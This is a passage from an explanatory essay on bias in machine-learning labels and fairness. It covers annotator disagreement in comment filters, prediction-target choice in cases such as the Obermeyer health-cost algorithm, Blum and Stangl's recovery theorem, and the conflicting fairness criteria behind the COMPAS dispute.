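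However, a soft label of 0.3 looks the same whether the same three people dissent every time or a different three do. It is also a share of votes, not the probability that the comment is abusive. If the three members are right about the code, the comment is abusive, and the 0.3 measures only the share of annotators who knew the code. The editor's formula for choosing a threshold assumed accurate probabilities of abuse, so she can't simply apply it to shares of votes. If she keeps a threshold of 0.5, the filter will leave all these comments up, as it did under majority voting.

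Developers can keep track of who disagreed by giving the model a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. All the layers draw on a shared part of the network that turns each comment into a list of numbers. If three of ten annotators would label a coded insult "abusive", a well-trained model of this kind would predict the three votes for and seven against, and show whose they were. Another design represents each annotator's habits as a second list of numbers and combines it with the list for the comment. This design needs fewer separate parts, so it suits projects with thousands of annotators who each label a few items.

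Keeping more detail about individual annotators helps only when the model can learn it. Yung and colleagues compared both designs with a soft-label model. With five broad labels, the design with a list of numbers for each annotator predicted individual annotators' answers correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the soft-label model. With 17 finer labels, the figures fell to 44 and 29 per cent. The design with separate outputs did worse than the soft-label model in both cases, getting only 10 per cent right with the finer labels. The soft-label model was best at predicting the overall spread of votes among the 17 labels.

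Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a way to turn predicted votes into a decision. As Xu and Jurgens describe it, the model predicts each person's vote using information about the comment, the individual annotator and the annotator's demographic group, and developers can then choose the make-up of a jury. Suppose the editor wants twelve jurors and hides a comment when most of them would call it abusive. If she gives the targeted group four seats, roughly its share of the annotators, only four jurors object and the coded insult stays up. If she gives the group seven seats, the comment is hidden because the jurors who object are now a majority.

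This makes the editor say openly whose judgement counts, which majority voting lets her avoid. However, Xu and Jurgens warn that when a model has few labels from a group, or describes the group too coarsely, its predictions may reflect stereotypes. The seven seats would then not represent the views of the group's members. Asking actual members about a sample of comments would be a sensible check.

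### Written rules or free judgement

All these techniques start from a fixed question for annotators, but developers choose that question too. In 2022 Röttger and colleagues urged developers to choose in advance between two approaches. Under a prescriptive approach, the newspaper writes down what counts as abuse and annotators apply the rules, so disagreements are errors to correct. Under a descriptive approach, annotators give their own judgement, and the newspaper wants to measure how they disagree.

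The wording of the question makes a large difference. In the 2019 experiment, workers with no extra information were much more likely to say that an AAE tweet could offend someone than that it offended them. If a dataset labeled both answers "offensive", its users could not tell which question people had answered.

If the newspaper's rules list the coded insult as abuse, the seven annotators have made a mistake, and training can correct it. If the newspaper instead asks annotators whether the comment would make them leave the discussion, all ten may have answered correctly. Rules are better for a filter that has to treat every commenter alike, while free judgements are better for finding what the rules have missed. The newspaper could start with free judgements, notice that the same three people keep objecting, ask them why, and then write a rule.

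However, rules reflect the views of the people who write them. Many hate-speech datasets came with detailed definitions, but Sap and colleagues point out in their later paper that some of them are still biased against AAE.

### People with unusual opinions

Perspectivist methods are meant to help people whom majority voting ignores, so it matters whether they predict those people's ratings well. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. Each algorithm learned from about 95 per cent of the ratings, then predicted ratings it had not seen.

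For each annotator, Lowmanstone and colleagues calculated the average share of other annotators who rated the same text differently. In the seven-to-three example, each of the three annotators in the minority would score 7/9, or 0.78, and each of the seven in the majority would score 3/9, or 0.33. The researchers then tested whether predictions were less accurate for annotators with higher scores, comparing annotators only within the same dataset and algorithm.

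For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the average squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared width of the rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, that adds 250 to the squared error. If an algorithm's typical error is 20 points for an average annotator (a squared error of 400), it would be about 25 points (a squared error of 650) for an annotator whose disagreement is one standard deviation higher. The pattern remained when the researchers left out any one of the six families of algorithms, so a few crude methods can't explain it.

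The researchers had also expected better predictions for people who had rated more texts, but found no significant effect. Yung and colleagues likewise found that workers who had given an average of 540 labels were no easier to predict than those who had given 93, and that workers who often disagreed with the majority were harder to predict. With 17 labels to choose from, the model was right 25 per cent of the time for these workers and 44 per cent for those who usually agreed.

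There are at least two possible reasons. One is that a model learns about each person partly from others who answer similarly, so it has less to learn from when someone's opinions are rare. Another is that some annotators disagree with everybody because they answer carelessly, and no algorithm can predict random clicks. Yung and colleagues found two workers who seemed to choose "no relation" whenever a passage was hard, and their model predicted that habit badly. Lowmanstone and colleagues' results are correlations, so they can't separate the two explanations. They also concern minorities of opinion, which may not match any social group.

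An annotator who disagrees with the others can still be predictable. The three members in the example always object to the same code, and a model with one output per annotator could learn this easily. Their objections would be harder to predict if they depended on information that wasn't in the text, such as who had written the comment.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that developers who want high performance should focus on instructions that increase agreement. That is good advice if the disagreement comes from confusion. But if new instructions merely persuaded the three members to vote with the seven, every algorithm would score better and the newspaper would lose its only sign that it was missing an insult.

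### Valette's objections

In *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, the linguist Mathieu Valette (2024) thinks that perspectivists have misdiagnosed the problem. Valette compares annotation to a production line, where computer scientists own the technology and design the work, while poorly paid annotators repeat small tasks without seeing what they are for. Valette objects that perspectivists, who complain that majority voting erases annotators' opinions, leave this arrangement alone. Keeping every vote does not improve the pay or working conditions of annotators who spend the day reading insults.

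A tired annotator may give a different answer from a rested one, and a developer who keeps every answer could mistake exhaustion for a difference in perspective. Better pay and shorter shifts might remove some disagreement that no statistical method can identify.

Valette's second objection is that perspectivists confuse sincerity with truth. An annotator who sincerely finds a comment harmless has told the researchers something about herself, but her opinion doesn't make the comment harmless. Valette quotes writers who called truth a "lie" and offered a "new theory of truth" based on the crowd, and links these claims to relativism. The criticism is fair when developers treat every vote as equally correct. It applies less to those who keep the votes only as evidence, since they can still conclude that seven sincere people failed to recognise a code. Valette concedes that perspectivists aren't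 offering alternative scientific truths.

Valette also complains that perspectivism makes discrimination visible and measurable but doesn't fight it. This is true, though people usually have to notice discrimination before they can fight it. In the example, the separate votes reveal the problem, but the insults stay online until the editor acts.

Valette would rather have skilled people build and study collections of text than pay crowds to label fragments. For hate speech, this could mean collecting everything written by an author whom researchers have identified as a habitual hater. That would protect annotators and could catch hatred expressed in polite words. But it would also classify the author's harmless remarks as hateful, and somebody would still have to decide who counts as a habitual hater.

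### Choosing the final output

The newspaper must either show or hide each comment, however many judgements it keeps. These are the results of several possible policies for a coded insult that three of ten annotators object to.

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority of annotators | stays |
| Hide it if at least half object | stays |
| Hide it if at least a quarter object | goes |
| Follow a twelve-person jury with four members of the targeted group | stays |
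| Follow a twelve-person jury with seven members of the targeted group | goes |
| Apply a written rule that lists the code as abuse | goes |

Every policy starts from the same ten votes, so the votes can't determine which policy is right. Xu and Jurgens call merging annotators' answers a normative choice as well as a technical one. They note that most studies in this area report gaps between groups without saying what a fair result would be. Sap and colleagues also leave open whose perspective should count.

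The newspaper could try to avoid choosing by giving every reader a personal filter. The three members would no longer see the insults, and the other seven would see no change. But the filters need good predictions for each reader, and Lowmanstone and colleagues found that predictions are worst for people with unusual opinions. The newspaper would also still have to decide whether to publish the insult to everybody else. The people it targets may care more about others seeing it than about reading it themselves.

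Before she chooses, the editor could explain the code to the seven annotators and ask them to label the comments again. If five of them change their answer, most of the disagreement came from not knowing what the code meant, and the old majority label was a mistake. If all seven understand the code and still see no reason to hide the comments, she has to decide how much weight to give the objections of the people the comments insult.

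## Choosing what the model predicts

Even labels that every annotator agrees on can measure the wrong thing. The newspaper cares about which comments hurt readers or drive them away, but its filter predicts whether annotators will call a comment abusive. The editor could save the cost of annotators by training the filter on readers' complaints instead, but it would then learn to hide comments that annoy the kind of reader who complains.

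### Measuring what nobody can observe

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social scientists' methods for this problem to machine learning. They distinguish a construct, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a person's social status, from its operationalisation, the procedure for measuring it from observable data. Operationalising a construct always requires assumptions. They argue that many harms blamed on biased algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and its operationalisation.

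Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, for instance, measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid within a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would lose benefits as a result. The system wrongly treated all wages paid within a month as one month's wages, even though the payment records and the addition were correct.

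Jacobs and Wallach recommend testing such assumptions. One test is whether a measure gives similar results when nothing has changed. A model that judged teachers by their pupils' test results gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Other tests are whether a measure agrees with established measures of the same construct, and whether it predicts what the construct ought to predict. However, agreement can mislead if two measures have the same flaw. Two scores for the risk of reoffending may agree because both use arrests as a proxy for crime, although police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes.

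Jacobs and Wallach say measurement is "never objective" because it needs assumptions, and they object to a company's description of its risk score as an objective method. Their view is close to that of Waseem and colleagues, but their practical advice differs. Jacobs and Wallach want developers to state and test their assumptions, which makes sense only if some measures are better than others.

### How a company settles on a target

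In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) draw on six months that one of them spent as a data scientist at an American company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Its managers hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads.

The team first decided that a good lead was someone a dealer could finance. The dealers' past decisions would have shown this, but few dealers shared them. The team turned to credit scores, which CarCorp had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the team chose to predict whether a person scored above 500. The model did little better than chance on people with scores near 500, and the company halted the project.

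Each substitution changed who could benefit. If the model had predicted dealers' decisions, the company could still have sent a person with a score of 480 to a dealer who had financed similar people. The 500 cut-off would have excluded that person. But a model of dealers' decisions would also have reproduced any prejudice in them, while the cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they used to turn away. Passi and Barocas say it is far from obvious which concern is more serious.

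The team never explicitly discussed the ethics of these choices. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found similar practical pressures when they interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care. Those data scientists weighed a target's validity against how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, whether it would work elsewhere and what resources it would require. If one target failed, they often swapped it for another.

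The CarCorp case is good evidence that developers make consequential choices before training begins. It is weaker evidence that those choices reflect the developers' social position, because the prediction target depended mostly on which data the company could get.

Ordinary testing won't reveal a bad target because, as Passi and Barocas point out, the test examples usually get their labels the same way as the training examples. Finding the mistake requires information from outside those labels.

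### Medical costs in place of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had that information for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

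The researchers studied a widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital. It used a year of a patient's insurance claims data, excluding race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The main sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, observed between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

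The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5 per cent, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

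A simplified case shows why better predictions wouldn't have helped. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 per condition on white patients and $1,500 on Black patients. A white patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four both cost $6,000, so a perfect prediction of cost gives them the same score.

To estimate how many places this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

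This shows how large the problem was, but not how a better algorithm would perform. The swaps used illnesses recorded in the year being predicted, data no algorithm would have in advance, and never brought in a sicker white patient from below the threshold. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models, identical except for the target, on the hospital's data. These are the results for the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

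| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing what the model predicted nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. The new group was also sicker overall.

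The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

### A value judgement or a mistake

Someone who thinks bias is permanent can find support in this case. The usual measures of accuracy didn't reveal the bias. A simple count by race could have made the algorithm seem to favour Black patients, who made up about 12 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those selected automatically. The cost data couldn't show that cost was the wrong target, so somebody had to decide that places should go to the sickest patients and not the most expensive ones. The manufacturer also had a reason to choose cost, since these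 programmes exist partly to save money.

But health systems had largely made that value judgement already, by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Given that aim, using cost to measure need was a factual mistake, as the illness data showed. Correcting it required a new prediction target but no new theory of learning. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable".

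Researchers disagree about whether standard checks would have caught the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed conventional tests of validity. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such tests would have exposed the problem, because Black and white patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy. The result depends on what the tester intends to measure. Cost is a good measure of how much care people use but a poor measure of how much they need, so a tester who set out to measure need and compared the two groups would have found the difference in health.

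The new target didn't remove all the bias, and the 84 per cent figure also relies on a proxy, since the records include only chronic conditions that somebody has diagnosed. Black patients in the sample were sicker but had fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94, so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses. If so, the true gap was wider than reported. This makes the exact percentage uncertain but gives little reason to doubt that the change helped.

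Researchers have since looked for ways to catch such mistakes earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white, was enough to identify the least biased of the same three targets, though someone still has to propose the targets to compare.

Adding inputs can also do harm when the target is biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explores this with the same health-care case. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives far from any clinic and so costs less. Adding distance to the inputs makes a model better at predicting cost and worse at finding sick patients.

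### Whether programs are easier to catch than people

Doctors choosing the patients without software might have been just as biased, and nobody could have rerun their decisions to find out. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that discrimination by algorithms should therefore be easier to prove than discrimination by people. People lie about their reasons, and often don't know them. An investigator can rerun an algorithm with one fact about an applicant changed, and can inspect the data and target its designers chose.

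Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two programs to answer the usual objection that nobody can read a complex model and see how it decides. The "screener" scores each applicant, and may be unreadable. The "trainer" produces the screener, and its designers have to state exactly what it should optimise. At the hospital, the target was total cost, and once the researchers knew that, they could explain the gap in illness.

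Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that a program sometimes needs to know people's race to treat them fairly. If teachers write weaker recommendations for Black pupils than the pupils deserve, only a program with access to race can learn that those pupils do better at college than their letters suggest. Discrimination law often restricts using race in this way.

The hospital data allow a limited comparison with human judgement. Doctors had the final say over enrolment, and 19.2 per cent of the patients they enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9 per cent. The doctors were working from the algorithm's scores, though, so this doesn't show how they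 would have chosen without it.

The argument also depends on access to an algorithm's data. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its target and the patients' later health, but they note that most researchers have to study commercial algorithms from outside. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that access matters, and they call it naive, even dangerous, to treat "algorithmic" as a synonym for "objective". They want the law to make companies store their training data and open it to examination, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

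Finding a gap also doesn't show that it is unjust. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that flags human or machine decisions that favour members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, regardless of intent. To use it, an investigator has to define "qualified", which is again a choice of target.

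### When past decisions are the only labels

The hospital could use records of illness instead of cost, but a university may have only its past admissions decisions. Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested the effect of bias in such labels. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions officers' scores, from 4 to 20, as correct. Then they raised men's scores by an average of *b* points, lowered women's by the same average, and trained models on the altered scores.

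The models read the applications as embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model computes from text. The researchers left out the applicants' recorded gender, but the embeddings revealed it almost perfectly. To measure bias, they rewrote each application in a male and a female version and compared the predicted scores. Their formula for the average advantage of the male version was

bias = −0.67 + 2*b* × 0.912,

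where 0.912 is how much the rewriting changed the estimated probability that the applicant was a man. With *b* = 1, the male version gained about 1.2 points. With *b* = 2.5, it gained 3.9, and almost no women remained in the top fifth. The −0.67 means that the model slightly favoured women even when it learned from the original scores, perhaps because the embeddings missed something relevant that differed between men and women.

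If the inputs had contained no information about gender, the second term would have been zero. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found a matching pattern across several datasets. Biased labels did more damage where other features revealed people's group, and had no significant effect on the fairness measure in two datasets where those features revealed little.

To fix this, Islev and colleagues replaced the embeddings with hundreds of expert-written criteria, such as grades in relevant courses, and had a language model score each application on them. The models then selected groups that were better qualified and had smaller gender disparities. The experts' criteria are value judgements too, but applicants and critics could read them and object, which they can't do with an embedding.

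### Recovering the right rule from biased labels

Developers can sometimes keep the biased labels and still learn the right rule. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved this in *Recovering from Biased Data* for training under a fairness constraint called equal opportunity. Among comments labelled harmless, the newspaper's filter would have to show the same share of those in AAE as of those in mainstream English.

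Suppose the archive has 800 comments in mainstream English and 200 in African American English (AAE). The best possible filter would show half of each group's comments and be right 80 per cent of the time. But annotators wrongly mark half of the harmless AAE comments as abusive.

| | Mainstream | AAE, in truth | AAE, as labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments the best filter shows | 320 harmless, 80 abusive | 80 harmless, 20 abusive | 40 harmless, 60 abusive |
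| Comments the best filter hides | 80 harmless, 320 abusive | 20 harmless, 80 abusive | 10 harmless, 90 abusive |

In both rows, most AAE comments are now labeled "abusive", so a model trained in the ordinary way makes the fewest apparent errors by hiding every AAE comment.

| Filter | Errors according to the labels | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hides all AAE comments and judges the others correctly 80% of the time | 210 | 260 |
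| Best filter | 230 | 200 |
| Hides everything | 450 | 500 |

The first filter would also score better on a test that used the same labels. The equal-opportunity constraint rules it out, because that filter shows 320 of the 400 mainstream comments labelled harmless and none of the 50 in AAE. The best filter shows 80 per cent of each group (320 and 40 comments). A filter that hid all the AAE comments could satisfy the constraint only by hiding all the mainstream ones too, which would cause far more errors. Training with the constraint therefore selects the best filter, and real errors fall from 260 to 200.

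The theorem requires several assumptions.

- The labels for the larger group are correct.
- The best filter shows the same share of each group's comments and is wrong equally often in both, so the two groups have the same base rate of harmless comments.
- The best filter's errors fall at random.
- Annotators mislabel in one direction only, and at random among the smaller group's harmless comments. (The theorem also allows comments from this group to be missing at random, at different rates for harmless and abusive ones.)
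- The filter can tell which group a comment belongs to, and there is unlimited data.

The smaller group must also not be too large, nor the best filter too unreliable. If *r* is the smaller group's share of the data, *η* the best filter's error rate and *ν* the share of harmless comments mislabelled, the condition for labelling bias alone is

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)(1 − 2*ν*) − *η*] > 0.

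This means the best filter must still make fewer apparent errors than hiding everything. In the example, *r* = 0.2, *η* = 0.2 and *ν* = 0.5, which gives 0.44. Even if annotators mislabelled 90 per cent of the harmless AAE comments, the result would be 0.31 and the method would still work.

For this filter, the most doubtful assumption is that the annotators' mistakes are random. Suppose they misread one joking phrase, and all 50 of their mistakes are among the 80 harmless comments that the best filter would show. That leaves 30 comments labelled harmless in the first row and 20 in the second. The best filter then shows only 60 per cent of the AAE comments labelled harmless, against 80 per cent of the mainstream ones, so the constraint excludes it.

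The choice of constraint matters too. A stricter constraint that also required equal rates of showing comments labelled abusive would rule out the best filter even in the original example, because that filter shows 20 per cent of such comments in mainstream English and 40 per cent in AAE.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the theorem to any data distribution, provided that the best classifier is itself fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions. But no one can establish from the biased data alone that these conditions hold. In the example, the labels mark 50 per cent of mainstream comments and 25 per cent of AAE comments as harmless. Annotators' mistakes could explain the difference, but the labels could also be correct if the AAE comments in this batch were abusive more often. In that case the constraint would raise real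 errors from 210 to 230.

So anyone who uses the theorem has to explain how the bias arose. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) has users write these explanations as explicit probabilistic rules, so that other people have specific claims to dispute. One of its examples is using days worked in the past three years as a proxy for job stability, which counts against women who took maternity leave.

The newspaper could also test the account by asking fluent AAE speakers to relabel a random sample of the comments without seeing the original labels. Their answers would show roughly how many harmless comments the annotators had marked as abusive, and whether the mistakes clustered around particular phrases. If the mistakes did cluster, the newspaper would do better to correct those labels than to rely on the constraint.

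## Conflicting definitions of fairness

Even if the newspaper has correct labels and a target that everybody accepts, two readers could call the filter biased for opposite reasons. They would be relying on different fairness criteria, which are mathematical conditions on a model's predictions or errors across groups. It may be mathematically impossible for the editor to satisfy both readers.

### Four criteria

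Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria, but most of the debate concerns four. In the formulas below, *Y* is 1 if a comment is abusive and 0 if it is harmless. *D* is 1 if the filter hides the comment and 0 if it doesn't, *S* is the filter's score, and *G* is the group (*a* for AAE, *m* for mainstream English). P(*D* = 1 | *G* = *a*) is the probability that the filter hides a comment, given that it is in AAE.

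Demographic parity requires the filter to hide the same share of each group's comments:

P(*D* = 1 | *G* = *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = *m*).

This definition doesn't account for how many of each group's comments are abusive. If one group wrote more abuse than the other, even a filter that never made a mistake would not meet it.

Equal error rates, also called equalised odds, require the filter to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups:

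P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *m*)

P(*D* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *a*) = P(*D* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *m*).

The first line compares false positive rates, the shares of harmless comments the filter hides. The second compares false negative rates, the shares of abusive comments it misses.

Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups. For every score *s*,

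P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = *m*).

If 60 per cent of the mainstream comments with a certain score are abusive, 60 per cent of the AAE comments with that score must also be abusive. A stricter version also requires that score to be 0.6.

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups, and requires similar people to get similar results. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, adapt a definition by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues:

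if *d*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *ε*, then *d*′(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) ≤ *ε*′.

Here *d* measures how much two people *x* and *y* differ in ways that matter for the task, *d*′ measures how much their results *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) differ, and *ε* and *ε*′ are small tolerances. Somebody has to decide which differences matter. Yes-or-no decisions also cause trouble. For example, a filter with a threshold of 0.75 treats comments scoring 0.749 and 0.751 in opposite ways.

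### The COMPAS dispute

Courts in several parts of the United States use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants are to commit another crime. It gives each person a score from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire about matters such as past arrests, work and housing. The questionnaire doesn't ask about race.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28.0 per cent of Black defendants and 47.7 per cent of white defendants as lower risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

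Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. In ProPublica's data, 63 per cent of the Black defendants rated higher risk were arrested again, compared with 59 per cent of the white ones. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the scores were also roughly calibrated. She still found large gaps in error rates when she used a higher cut-off for "higher risk" than ProPublica's, which some critics had called too low.

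So both sides had their numbers right. ProPublica was asking for equal error rates, and its critics for calibration or something close to it.

### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict follows from a single equation. For any group, let

- *p* be the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend,
- PPV be the positive predictive value, the share of people rated high risk who reoffend,
- FPR be the false positive rate, the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the program rates high risk, and
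- FNR be the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom it rates low risk.

In a group of *N* people, *Np* reoffend, and the program correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them. It also wrongly flags *N*(1 − *p*) × FPR of the others. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Therefore

*N*(1 − *p*) × FPR = *Np*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by *N*(1 − *p*) gives

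FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose that the positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.8 and the false negative rate (FNR) is 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of the first group and a fifth of the second reoffend.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
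| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Suppose a court uses a program to rate people's risk of reoffending. A high-risk rating is equally reliable in two groups, and the program catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second. This can happen even if the program's designers aren't prejudiced. If the court required that gap to be closed, the groups would instead differ in how reliable a high-risk rating is or in the share of reoffenders caught.

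| Equal in both groups | Result with a 50% base rate | Result with a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPV (80%) and FNR (20%) | FPR is 20% | FPR is 5% |
| FPR (20%) and FNR (20%) | PPV is 80% | PPV is 50% |
| PPV (80%) and FPR (5%) | FNR is 80% | FNR is 20% |

Under the second policy, judges would have good reason to take a high-risk rating less seriously for one group. Under the third, the program would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders in the first group.

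Chouldechova's theorem is that if PPV is equal across groups and base rates differ, the two error rates cannot both be equal across groups. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones, so equal PPV made some gap in error rates unavoidable. Both error rates can still be equal if predictions are perfect, or if the program misses some reoffenders but never wrongly flags anybody, because its FPR is then zero in every group.

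Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that haven't yet become yes-or-no decisions. They require the strict version of calibration. They also require reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people who don't reoffend. Call these averages *y* and *x*. With calibrated scores, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

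*p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*.

Unless the predictions are perfect (*x* = 0 and *y* = 1), this can be rearranged as

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. Replacing the program with a judge would not help, because the proof doesn't depend on who or what assigns the scores.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that the two sides are answering different questions. A judge who sees a high-risk rating wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, while a defendant who wouldn't reoffend wants to know how likely the program was to rate him high-risk.

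Chouldechova shows how unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal sentences. Suppose a court gives people rated high risk five years and everyone else two. With ProPublica's false positive rates, Black defendants who wouldn't reoffend would get on average 3 × (0.449 − 0.235) = 0.64 years, or nearly eight months, more than white defendants who wouldn't.

### Beliefs about the groups

Friedler and colleagues argue that the choice of fairness criterion depends on beliefs about what the data measure. They distinguish the qualities that ought to decide a case, such as an applicant's ability, from what an institution can observe, such as exam marks, and from the decision itself.

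Suppose 40 per cent of one group pass a university's entrance exam and 20 per cent of another. One admissions officer believes that the exam measures ability well, a view that Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". She thinks it is fair to treat people with similar marks similarly, and that equal admission rates would mean turning away stronger applicants. Her colleague believes that the groups are equally able and that the exam distorts the comparison ("we're all equal"). He thinks equal admission rates would correct this distortion, while going by marks would discriminate. They can't settle the argument by looking at the marks, because they disagree about what the marks measure.

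*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies this to reoffending. If police arrest one group more readily for the same crimes, its recorded reoffending rate will be higher even if the true rates are equal. The paper notes that researchers typically can't measure the true rates, so they have to make assumptions about them.

In many cases, though, these beliefs can be at least partly tested. Obermeyer and colleagues, for instance, could check the hospital's cost data against records of illness, and victim surveys provide some evidence about crime that doesn't come from arrests. Both beliefs can also be wrong, since two groups may really differ while the exam exaggerates the difference.

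But some people treat groups as equal for moral rather than factual reasons. Friedler and colleagues allow for the view that groups differ only because of circumstances such as poor schools, and that admissions officers shouldn't hold those circumstances against applicants. Better exams wouldn't refute that view, because it is about what applicants deserve.

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell classify fairness criteria by whether a model that perfectly reproduced its labels would always satisfy them. Suppose a company has hired 30 per cent of its male applicants and 10 per cent of its equally qualified female applicants. If those decisions are the labels, a model that copies them all makes no errors, so its error rates are equal for men and women. It also selects men at a rate 20 percentage points higher than women, which violates demographic parity.

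Wachter and colleagues call equal error rates and calibration "bias preserving" and demographic parity "bias transforming". They count 13 of 20 criteria in a 2018 review as bias preserving. They argue that European Union non-discrimination law aims to change existing inequality, so companies that choose a bias-preserving criterion may have to justify it.

The test is useful, but the name "bias preserving" can mislead. A model that perfectly predicted which patients would fall ill would also satisfy these criteria, and it would preserve an accurate diagnosis. Such a criterion can sometimes help even when the labels are biased, as in Blum and Stangl's theorem, which uses one to recover the right rule. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a bank that blindly enforced demographic parity might lend to people who couldn't repay, driving some of them into bankruptcy and making inequality worse.

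Equal error rates are hard to verify in practice. A bank can count how many loans it gives each group, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It therefore can't calculate its error rates on new applicants unless it lends to some people it expects to default.

### Coins and rooms

One reply to the theorems is that fairness never required most of these criteria. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person then goes into room A or room B at random. A program reads each label, uses it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The program ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

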